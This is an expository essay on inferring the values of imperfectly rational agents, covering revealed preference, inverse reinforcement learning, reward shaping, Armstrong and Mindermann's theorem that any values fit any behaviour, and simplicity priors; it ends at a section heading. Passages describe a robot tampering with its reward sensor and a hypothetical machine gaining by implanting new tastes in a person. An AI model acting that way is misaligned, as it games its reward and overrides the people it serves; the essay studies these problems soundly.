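# Inferring the values of agents who are not fully rational: the sceptical problem and the replies to it

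## What it takes to read values off behaviour

People routinely work out what others want by watching what they do, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed formal methods for doing this. All these methods face the difficulty that a person's behaviour depends both on what she values and on how well she pursues it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a woman decides at breakfast to have salad for lunch, but at one o'clock buys a slice of cake. Perhaps she wanted cake more and the plan was never serious. Or she wanted the salad and gave in at the counter. She may have believed, wrongly, that the café had run out of salad, or she may simply have pointed at the wrong tray. The purchase looks the same in every case, but a friend who brings her lunch tomorrow should bring cake in the first case and salad in the other three.

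Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a similar example using routes on a map. An imaginary agent, Alice, takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but turns off when she passes a doughnut shop and eats there. No simple preference explains her route, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone to another branch of the shop, nearer to where she started, and someone set on the café would have kept going. A program that weighed the possible explanations inferred that either Alice chooses very erratically or she preferred the café and failed to foresee the temptation. A second agent, Beth, takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed.

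### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer behaviour on choices alone, without measuring satisfaction. If a shopper can afford either the salad or the cake and buys the cake, she reveals a preference for the cake. From enough purchases at different prices and incomes, an economist can work out how she ranks everything she buys. On this approach, people's choices show what they want because people choose what they most want.

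The inference works only if her choices are consistent. If she takes cake when she could have had salad, she must never take salad when she could have had cake, as long as her tastes stay the same. Her choices also must not form a cycle, such as cake over salad, salad over soup and soup over cake. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases passes a suitable version of this consistency test exactly when there is a well-behaved utility function (a numerical ranking of bundles of goods) that every purchase maximises within the shopper's budget.

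Passing the consistency test does not establish what a person values. A woman who gives in to temptation and buys cake at lunch every day chooses consistently, and the utility function that fits her choices ranks cake highest. Afriat's theorem shows only that she behaves *as if* she were maximising that function. To conclude that she values cake more than salad, an observer must also know what she believed about her options, because someone who thinks the salad has gone will buy cake even if she prefers salad. The observer must also assume that she makes no mistakes, which no consistency test can establish, since people can make the same mistake every time.

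Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the main formal statement of the sceptical case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They accept that revealed preference is often a good enough approximation, but object that people can take it too far. Failing to achieve a goal within reach does not show that a person wanted to fail. Economists have since devised welfare criteria for people whose choices conflict with one another.

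### Policies, reward functions and planners

To state the problem exactly, one has to separate what an agent values from how it acts on those values. An agent's *policy* is a complete account of what it does, or would do, in every situation. The woman's policy covers lunches she will never eat: what she would buy if cake cost twice as much, or if she had to order the night before. A *reward function* is a numerical stand-in for her values, and it gives a number to each action in each situation according to how good that action is. The *planner* is the rule, rational or not, that turns her reward function into her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann write p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy, so that

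p(R) = π.

A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is a hypothesis about what an agent values (R) and how it pursues those values (p). The pair is *compatible* if it yields the policy the observer sees. The four readings of the lunch are four such pairs.

| What happened | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted cake | Cake above salad | Takes the best option |
| She lapsed | Salad above cake | Overweights whatever is within reach |
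| She had a false belief | Salad above cake | Takes the best option on a wrong picture of the menu |
| She slipped | Salad above cake | Usually takes the best option, now and then another |

False beliefs are part of the planner here because Armstrong and Mindermann use p to represent everything about the agent's competence, including forgetfulness and short-sightedness. They also assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy and exactly how the environment responds to each action. No real observer knows nearly this much, but the assumption is useful because if a question about her values remains open even with this knowledge, watching her for longer will not settle it.

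The lapse is an example of *bias*, a systematic departure from rational choice in a predictable direction. The slip is *noise*, a random departure with no fixed direction. If a woman prefers salad but slips one time in ten, she will buy salad at about ninety of a hundred lunches, and an observer who simply counts her purchases will get her preference right. If she instead gives in whenever cake is in sight, she may buy cake at ninety of them, and the same observer will wrongly conclude that she prefers cake, with more confidence the longer he counts. Evans and colleagues give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the person values. Biases can also be peculiar. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay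 for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine.

Both definitions depend on a standard of rational choice, and there is no agreed standard. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the definitions of rationality used in artificial intelligence and found several. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every action, while a boundedly optimal agent does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources. A hurried choice of cake could count as a mistake under perfect rationality but as entirely proper under bounded optimality.

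### Inverse reinforcement learning

The formal study of this inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three methods for solving it, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. Part of the appeal is practical. A machine that merely copies a driver can do no better than the driver, but one that has learned what the driver was trying to achieve might do better,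 or cope with roads the driver never took.

Econometricians came to the same problem independently. They use dynamic discrete choice models to infer what workers care about from the jobs they accept, or how physicians trade risk against benefit from the treatments they choose. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under standard assumptions these models coincide with a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning. Econometricians attribute unpredictable choices to private shocks in the agent's payoffs, while computer scientists attribute them to a bonus the agent receives for randomising. Both explanations imply the same behaviour, so no record of choices can show which is correct. Either way, the method infers R from π by inverting a model of the planner, p, which someone has to supply.

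### Ambiguity that remains when the agent is perfectly rational

Knowing how an agent plans is not enough to identify its reward function. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour even when the observer knows that the agent always acts optimally by its own reward function. One of them assigns zero to everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. As a rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates, they proposed favouring reward functions under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

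Rescaling is the simplest source of this ambiguity. Multiply every reward by two, and the best action stays the best. *Reward shaping* is less obvious. Let b be the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward that comes one step later. Let F be any function that attaches a number to each situation (zero where the story ends), and let E[F(s')] be its expected value in the next situation. Then the reward function

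r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + b E[F(s')] − F(s)

has the same optimal policies as r. The reason is that the extra terms cancel. Whatever F adds when the agent is about to enter a situation, it takes away again, at the same discount, when the agent acts there. All that survives is −F for the starting situation, and this shifts every course of action by an equal amount.

Suppose the woman stands in the street and can walk to the café for salad, worth 10, or to the bakery for cake, worth 6. Walking is worth nothing in itself, she goes home after eating, and b is 0.9. Now let F be 10 in the bakery and 0 everywhere else. Walking to the bakery then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, eating the cake earns 6 − 10 = −4, and the totals are:

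- Original rewards: café 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9; bakery 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.
- Shaped rewards: café 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9; bakery 9 + 0.9 × (−4) = 5.4.

She goes to the café on either account. Yet by the original rewards she likes cake, and by the shaped ones she loves walking into bakeries and dislikes eating what they sell. (If she did find herself in the bakery she would still eat, because leaving without cake now earns −10.)

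Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that rescaling and shaping are the only changes to a reward function guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that when the environment is fixed and known, any change that keeps the same actions best in each situation is also safe. In the street example, cake could be worth 1 instead of 6 without changing the observed behaviour.

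Noise in an agent's choices narrows the range of reward functions that fit its behaviour. Kang sets out the result for agents that follow *softmax choice*, a noise model in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. For these agents, with the amount of noise fixed, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by shaping. Rescaling is now detectable, because doubling the rewards widens the gaps in value between options and the agent errs less often. An observer can therefore learn something about how much the agent cares from how often it errs. This works only if the observer knows the amount of noise, since an agent with doubled rewards and half the sensitivity to them makes each choice with the same probability as before.

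Skalse and colleagues argue that how much the ordinary ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is used for. The ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the application at hand. A friend who doubles all the woman's rewards, for example, will still bring her the right lunch. Shaping can do harm when circumstances change. Suppose the bakery closes, and anyone who walks there finds a locked door and ends up back in the street. Under the shaped rewards above, that walk still earns 9 each time. A machine built to maximise them would walk to the locked door for ever, for a total of 90, and ignore the café. The woman would not, so an observer who saw her on a day when the bakery was shut could rule out the shaped function. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on work by Amin and Singh, note that watching an optimal agent in a varied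 enough range of environments removes this part of the ambiguity. Only rescaling remains, which is harmless. Econometricians often remove the ambiguity by convention instead, treating the reward of one action in each situation as known. In the classic study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacing the engine.

### Ambiguity from an unknown planner

None of these remedies helps when the planner itself is in question. Suppose the observer learns that the woman chooses salad whenever she orders the night before and cake whenever she chooses at the counter. This rules out some pairs, but it doesn't show which choice is the mistake. The sight of cake may corrupt her judgement at the counter, or an anxious ideal of healthy eating may corrupt her advance order, so that she gets what she wants only at the counter. Both pairs yield this policy. Watching more lunches will reveal more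 of the policy, but the observer will face the same question about each new piece of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version, in which any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. They stress that this ambiguity, unlike the ordinary kind, need not shrink as the observer sees the agent in more tasks. It is also far more serious, because the reward functions that still fit can differ on everything that matters to the agent, so someone who assumes the wrong planner can try to help and give the agent something it does not want.

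Someone could grant all this and still hold that the woman has values that her behaviour does not reveal. The doubt is then about whether we can know her values, and further evidence or a defensible assumption about her planner might answer it. A more radical doubt is whether she has such values at all. She is disposed to order salad in advance and to take cake at the counter, and she has various thoughts about her health; possibly there is no further fact about which of these reflects what she *really* wants. A strict reading of revealed preference reaches a similar place by definition, because if preferring cake just means choosing it, she cannot choose it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up does not go that far. It describes a human who has a reward function and a planner, so one pair is the true one, and their theorem concerns whether an observer could find it. The fact that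 many pairs fit her policy is not evidence that none of them is true of her.

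## The argument that any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the woman's whole policy, so he can learn no more by watching her. He needs a way to choose among the planner-reward pairs that fit that policy.

### The theorem

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the agent chooses from finitely many actions in each situation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner, even if its policies do not pursue the reward or it returns the same policy for every reward function.

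**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove that any reward function R is compatible with any policy π, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives; then p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this trivial. They add that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. So the observed behaviour rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that could not have produced it.

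The planner in the proof describes the woman as someone who would order salad in advance and take cake at the counter no matter what she valued. Under that description, she could love cake, hate food or care only about the length of the queue. Nobody believes this of her, but the observer needs a reason other than her policy to reject the description, because it fits that policy exactly.

Probabilities do not get him out of the difficulty. An observer who reasons by Bayes' rule has to ask how probable her policy would be if she had a given reward function. The answer is a sum over planners,

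P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where P(p) is the probability he gave to each planner before he looked. Until he chooses those probabilities the sum has no value, and he cannot begin to update.

Economists face a milder version of this problem when they assume that agents are rational. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy results from an agent's rewards, her beliefs about what will happen next and her discount factor, and without further restrictions many combinations of these give the same policy. But the economist knows the rule that turns them into a policy. In a game where the server earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing, he can therefore treat the rewards as known and work out the beliefs. An observer who does not know the agent's planner has no such rule. Comparing the agent's behaviour across environments does not help him either, because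 for all he knows, she pursues her values in one environment and ignores them in another.

### Counting the pairs

In a very small world, we can count every planner-reward pair. (The example and its arithmetic are not Armstrong and Mindermann's.) The woman faces two situations, ordering the night before and choosing at the counter, and in each she can take salad or cake. If we consider only which is better in each situation, and not by how much, there are 4 possible value orderings and 4 possible policies. A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 4 orderings, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners and 256 × 4 = 1,024 planner-reward pairs.

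Now she orders salad in advance and takes cake at the counter. For any one ordering, a planner that fits must assign the observed policy to that ordering but may assign any policy to each of the other three, which leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. Across the four orderings, 256 pairs fit. If the observer began by treating all pairs as equally likely, each ordering still has a probability of 1/4. He did learn something about the pairs, since her advance order cut them from 1,024 to 512 and her choice at the counter cut them to 256, but each choice ruled out the same number of pairs for every ordering.

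Treating all planners as equally likely is itself an odd assumption. The observer could instead put half his probability on a planner that always takes the better option and spread the other half evenly over all 256 planners. Or he could put the first half on a planner that always takes the worse option.

| Better in advance, better at the counter | All planners equally likely | Half on "takes the better option" | Half on "takes the worse option" |
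|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, salad | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Salad, cake | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| Cake, salad | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Cake, cake | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The same two lunches now support opposite conclusions, and the whole difference comes from P(p).

Suppose the observer assumes only that she chooses well the night before, when no cake is in sight. This weaker assumption leaves 16 planners. Her advance order then shows that salad was better in advance, but "salad, salad" and "salad, cake" still have a probability of 1/2 each. To conclude that the cake was a lapse, he must also assume that the same lunch is better for her in both situations.

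### What a helper stands to lose

An observer usually wants to know someone's values in order to do something for her. *Formal regret* measures how badly he might do. It is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one for a given reward function, and it has nothing to do with the feeling of regret. If V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy can expect, then

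Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

The bound that Armstrong and Mindermann use comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that learn from a reward signal that may be false. One example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. Whether the robot stands in the shower or bakes cakes instead, the reading for that activity may be the false one.

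Their proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and in the mirror world each true reward r becomes 1 − r. The fault in the signal also changes, so that the machine receives the same readings. It therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and over t steps its true rewards in the two add up to t. Let M be the most reward available in the original world, m the least, and G the amount the machine collects there.

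- In the original world its regret is M − G.
- In the mirror world the most available is t − m and the machine collects t − G, so its regret is G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half that amount. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest shows that the machine's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of any policy.

A friend who brings the woman lunch for ten days is in this position if he cannot tell whether she wants salad every day or cake every day. If the right lunch scores 1 and the wrong one 0, always bringing salad gives him a regret of 0 if she wants salad and 10 if she wants cake. Bringing each five times gives him a regret of 5 either way, and no other schedule guarantees a lower one.

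For Armstrong and Mindermann, a person's behaviour plays the part of the false signal, as a corrupted version of the policy that would serve her values best. Since Theorem 1 leaves every reward function open, the bound carries over: for any policy π that a helper might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Doing nothing is a policy too, so a helper cannot escape by standing back.

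This bound describes the worst case, not how likely it is. A helper who has grounds for discarding half the reward functions may do much better. Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the signal has no connection with the truth. They take the theorem as a reason to look for assumptions, such as a set of situations where the designers have ensured that the signal is sound, and a limit on how many other situations are corrupt. Some of their methods do well under such assumptions, but they also prove that machines which use Bayes' rule to correct for corruption can still suffer nearly the maximum regret, even when the assumptions are strong.

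### Reading coercion as desire

A complete policy covers what a person would do if someone threatened her, drugged her or operated on her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann use this to extend the ambiguity to coercion. In their example, a machine decides at the outset either to leave a person alone or to override her behaviour. Say she buys salad when left alone and cake at every opportunity after an override. They consider two planners. Under the first, she is rational whatever the machine does. Under the second, she is rational only when left alone, and after an override she does what the machine imposed, whatever she values. They also consider two reward functions. In one she values salad throughout, and in the other she values salad normally and cake after an override.

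Her policy excludes only one of the four combinations. If she were always rational and always valued salad, she would go on buying salad after the override, and she does not. Three readings remain:

- She is rational throughout, and the override changed her tastes. She now gets what she wants.
- She values salad throughout, and the machine forces her to buy cake.
- The machine forces her to buy cake, and by coincidence she has come to value cake as well.

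Armstrong had earlier published a simpler example in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses another button. The switch could stand for coercive brain surgery, for release from tiresome social obligations, or for a change in which button gives the agent pleasure. The agent's complete algorithm is known, and it fits all three interpretations equally well. One commenter asked what the values of a retractable pen are, since a pen also changes its behaviour when someone presses a button. The comparison is fair to the theorem, which applies to anything with a policy and includes no test for whether a thing has values. Someone replied that many human values also shift with random considerations that may or may not be relevant to them.

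To separate force from persuasion, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high formal regret. If she still values salad, buying cake all day loses her a lot of reward, and the machine has overridden her. If her tastes have changed, she loses none. The definition can therefore be applied only after someone has decided which reward function is hers. They also acknowledge the awkward consequence that, because there is no natural zero point, a machine that merely fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her too.

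The ambiguity also gives the machine a reason to change her values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 99 per cent sure she values salad throughout, and that leaving her alone is worth 10 by those values. If it instead implants a taste for something very easy to supply, her resulting behaviour is worth 9.5 by her salad values and 100 by the implanted ones. The override then has an expected worth of 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4, so the machine does better by its own measure if it goes ahead. If she was not fully rational to begin with, it gains even when it has no doubt about her values, because it can make her pursue them perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would object to losing here.

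### Hume's gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem. David Hume remarked in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. In their comparison, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

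The comparison works if Hume was making a point about logic, which is how Pigden reads him in *Hume on Is and Ought*. Logicians of Hume's time assumed that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that its premises lack, so premises without an "ought" cannot yield one. A description of behaviour does not mention values either, so no conclusion about values follows from it by logic alone. The principle also applies outside values. No conclusion about germs follows by logic alone from a list of symptoms, but doctors still diagnose infections because they add premises about what germs do. Pigden argues that Hume also left room for definitions that would link "is" to "ought". A strict version of revealed preference makes a similar link between behaviour and values by equating what a person prefers with what she chooses.

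The comparison works much less well as one between facts and obligations. To say that the woman values salad above cake is to make a factual claim about her. An observer can conclude that a miser values money above his children without thinking that the miser ought to, or that anyone ought to help him get money. The observer is inferring one fact from another, which is hard for the ordinary reason that different causes can have the same effect. This matters for the replies, because other kinds of evidence might help to close the gap if part of it is between effects and hidden causes. No discovery about the woman's mind could help if the gap were purely between is and ought.

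Still, the problem involves an "ought", because calling the cake a lapse means comparing her choice with how someone with her aims *ought* to choose. A description of her behaviour does not include that standard, and Hume might not have supplied one either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, scholars disagree about whether he thought it contrary to reason to neglect the known means to one's own ends. On the sceptical interpretation, he did not, so it would not be irrational for her to fail to do what would get her the salad she wants.

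According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some readers take Hume to deny only that strict demonstration can reveal moral properties, which leaves probable reasoning available. Armstrong and Mindermann claim more in this respect. Their argument also applies to probable reasoning, because their observer cannot assign a probability to the agent's policy until he has assigned probabilities to planners.

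### People read each other's values every day

People seem to infer each other's values from behaviour alone all the time, which the theorem rules out. A friend sees the woman hesitate at the counter and guesses that she will wish she had taken the salad. She agrees, another friend makes the same guess, and the next day she brings salad from home.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree about each other's wants and mistakes, they must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hold that people do not learn them from observation. People's everyday success in inferring values therefore does not refute the theorem, because they start with the right assumptions and the theorem concerns an observer who starts with none.

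The friends' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two people who share an assumption will agree whether or not it is true. The woman may rely on the same assumption when she interprets herself. Correct predictions about her lunches don't show which of the compatible pairs is right either, because all of these pairs predict the same lunches. Hume's own account of how people read one another also relies on what they share. He held that a person's "countenance and conversation" convey her passion to an onlooker, who comes to feel it himself because human beings resemble one another in their bodies and in the causes of their passions. He thought that this mechanism works less well when the two people are less alike.

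A commenter on a later posting of Armstrong's argument suggested that the necessary assumptions might be few and obvious. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to rule out the hypothesis that he always acts against his values. Armstrong replied that particular hypotheses are easy to rule out, but that a vast number remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing the reasonable reward function by hand. The commenter expected a modest set of examples to generalise. Neither proved his case, but the commenter's example depends on more than behaviour. A man who wanted to be stabbed and always acted against his wishes would also have made the sandwich, so the commenter could exclude that possibility only because he already knew what he wanted.

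Another commenter, replying to the original post, proposed assuming only that agents learn. A small child offered a cupcake and a cricket might eat the cricket at first and cry. If the child reliably takes the cupcake by the fiftieth trial, an observer could infer that the child prefers cupcakes without assuming that the first choices were good. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a formal problem of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Their observer watches a learner who chooses badly at first. They assume either that the learner's average formal regret shrinks towards zero or that its behaviour approaches a softmax policy based on the best values attainable. In each setting, they either prove guarantees for some methods of inference or prove that no guarantee is possible. The assumption that agents learn is far weaker than perfect rationality, but it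 still restricts the planner, and behaviour cannot confirm it. For example, if the woman takes cake more often each month, she may be discovering what she likes or falling into a habit she would rather not have.

### What the reviewers questioned

Armstrong and Mindermann published the paper in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which made the reviews of a draft public. The three reviewers disagreed sharply about the draft's worth. One thought it excellent and had only minor complaints about clarity. Another thought it made strong claims with few facts to support them, and pointed out that it included no experiment with human subjects. This reviewer was also unsure what the main claim was, since inverse reinforcement learning usually aims to reproduce good performance, and existing methods do that fairly well even when they fail to recover the true reward function.

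Theorem 1 is a mathematical result, so an experiment could not bear on it. The complaint has more force against the paper's claim that the ambiguity is "practically relevant". How often a helper does serious harm when it assumes the wrong planner depends on how people actually err, and the theorem contains no information about that.

The remaining reviewer questioned the originality of the no-free-lunch result, which includes the regret bound. An unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown corruption of the reward signal, and Everitt and colleagues had already proved what follows when nothing limits the corruption. Armstrong and Mindermann responded that the earlier work had nothing to do with inferring rewards. The reviewer did not accept this, and the published paper credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues. The reviewer considered the paper's real contribution to be its argument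 that preferring simple explanations does not help, and advised them to emphasise that argument more and the no-free-lunch result less.

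## Preferring the simplest explanation

The sun has risen every morning on record. This fits the hypothesis that it always will and the hypothesis that it will stop rising next Tuesday equally well. No-free-lunch theorems generalise the point by showing that, averaged over every logically possible world, no method of learning does better than any other. Scientists get round this with Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who follows the rule expects the sun to rise on Tuesday and will find out if he is wrong.

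Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, and that it probably favours the wrong answer. Armstrong wrote in his blog post that he had at first thought it might help, and the planner in the proof of Theorem 1 does look so contrived that it seems easy to rule out this way.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* (K) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a complete description of it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. To turn complexity into probability, an observer gives each hypothesis a starting weight proportional to 2^−K, so every extra bit halves the weight. Armstrong and Mindermann use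 this measure because it is the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of.

### Three pairs that fit trivially

They then build three *degenerate pairs*, which fit a policy without explaining it. For the woman who orders salad in advance and takes cake at the counter, the pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 for every action | Produces her actual policy, whatever the rewards |
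| She always wants exactly what she does | 1 for salad in advance and for cake at the counter, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| She always does the opposite of what she wants | −1 for salad in advance and for cake at the counter, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The planner contains the whole policy in the first pair, and the reward function contains it in the other two. The other component of each pair contains almost no information.

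Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7 states that, in a reasonable programming language, all three are among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy. The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it may be. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, so one more instruction turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. A few further instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the rewards and output this policy" or "give 1 for what this policy does and 0 for everything else". If all these instructions together take c bits, then

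K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c.

Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable language as one in which c is small, so their result follows partly from the definition. The definition is easy to satisfy, though, because in most programming languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes one short loop.

### Reversing values and planner together

The third degenerate pair is the second with a minus sign on each half, and the same trick works on any pair. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

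(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), which is only a couple of minus signs longer (Proposition 8). A sensible account of the woman might be that she values salad but lapses when cake is within reach. In the reversed account, she loves cake and dislikes salad, but orders salad because she aims at whatever she likes least. Her lapse at the counter happens to get her the cake. A friend who relied on the wrong account would always bring her the lunch she likes less.

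The sensible account and its reverse differ in length by a few bits, and which is shorter depends on the language. A five-bit gap makes the shorter account 32 times as probable as the other. In a language with a built-in command for finding the lowest number and none for finding the highest, the reversed account may be shorter.

### Why more evidence does not help

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose that the woman's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair 1,010 and a sensible pair 1,300. These numbers are invented, but with them the starting odds against the sensible pair are 2^(1,300 − 1,010) = 2^290 to 1, or about 2 × 10^87 to 1.

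Observers often start with bad odds and recover as evidence comes in. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses A and B change only when one of them makes the evidence more probable than the other does:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Compatible pairs all predict the same policy, so the term in the first brackets is always 1, and the odds remain 2^290 to 1 however many lunches the observer watches. Simplicity still helps him predict what she will do at a lunch he has not seen, but it doesn't help him separate her values from her mistakes.

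Physics has theories of this kind too. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, Armstrong imagines tiny invisible angels who push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could count against the angels, but this does not matter, because a physicist who believed in them would still make all the right predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but a machine acting on one would behave very differently from a machine acting on the other. One commenter compared the claim that a man is making a mistake by drinking coffee, because he would rather wake up without it, with the claim that he is making a mistake by not taking heroin, because once he had tried it he would behave like someone who wanted it. Each claim can fit everything the man does.

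### How complex is a sensible account?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would judge reasonable is well above the minimum complexity (Conjecture 9), but Propositions 7 and 8 do not establish how complex such a pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann could hardly prove the conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair, and anyone who had one could search for a pair that met it. Their case for it is qualitative and has three parts.

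A reasonable pair has to describe bias in great detail. It must specify how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what each person will pay for each product, and so how much formal regret the person incurs in every situation. Specifying regret is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because it is either zero throughout or the same at every step.

Much of this detail also seems to go beyond what the policy contains, because people who see the same behaviour judge it differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers conflict with standard decision theory. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing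 an argument. In another study, the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. Specifying one reasonable pair therefore requires saying whose judgement it follows, and perhaps at what time.

Their last piece of evidence is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one. They call this indicative and do not claim it as proof.

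The disagreement among judges is good evidence that a sensible pair needs some extra bits, but it does not show how many. A gap of only 20 bits, though, already gives odds of about a million to one against the sensible pair. The woman's brain might contain something like a short list of values and a short list of biases, and the shortest description of her policy might use them. Conjecture 9 would then be false. Even so, the sensible pair would only match the degenerate ones, because Proposition 7 guarantees that the degenerate pairs are never more than c bits longer.

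The odds of 2^290 to 1 also compare only two pairs, and there may be many sensible ones. Suppose the extra 290 bits only select one of 2^290 sensible pairs, all of which agree that she values salad. Together, these pairs would have as much weight as the degenerate pair. This would answer the argument from Conjecture 9, but not Proposition 8. Each of those pairs has a reversed twin of almost the same complexity, so even after adding up the weights, an observer would be about as confident that she values salad as that she hates it.

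### Other ways to measure simplicity

All these figures depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormously long program. Complexities in two languages never differ by more than a fixed constant, the length of a description of one language in the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In ordinary prediction the constant matters less as data accumulate. Here no amount of data can offset it, so the choice of language permanently determines the answer. The objection is correct, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede it, but it gives the observer no way to proceed, because he would already have to know which pair is sensible to design a language that favours it.

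Another suggestion is to count running time as well as length. The pair on which she always wants what she does is short but slow. To choose from a menu of fifty dishes, the planner has to look up the reward for each one, and each time the reward function runs her entire policy to check whether she would choose that dish. One standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so a fiftyfold delay adds only about six bits. A stricter measure adds the running time itself. Proposition 10 states that the pair on which she wants nothing remains among the simplest on both measures, since its planner never uses the rewards and takes no longer than the policy does. The other two pairs also remain among the simplest if a planner may read the program that computes the rewards, because it can then recognise the pattern "1 for whatever this policy does" and run the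 policy just once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this result.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails for a simpler reason. The first degenerate pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the other two have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one can then mix them. For example, one could say that the woman wants nothing when she orders in advance, but wants exactly what she takes when she is at the counter. The planner then encodes part of the policy and the reward function encodes the rest, in whatever proportion the rule requires. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most suggestions of this sort come from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from a principled view of what planners and rewards are like.

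Machine-learning engineers rarely compute Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do in general. Instead, they use *regularisation*, which penalises complicated models during training. Rohin Shah, who reposted Armstrong's original argument, found the proof suggestive but warned that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every such penalty.

### Scoring values by how well the agent pursues them

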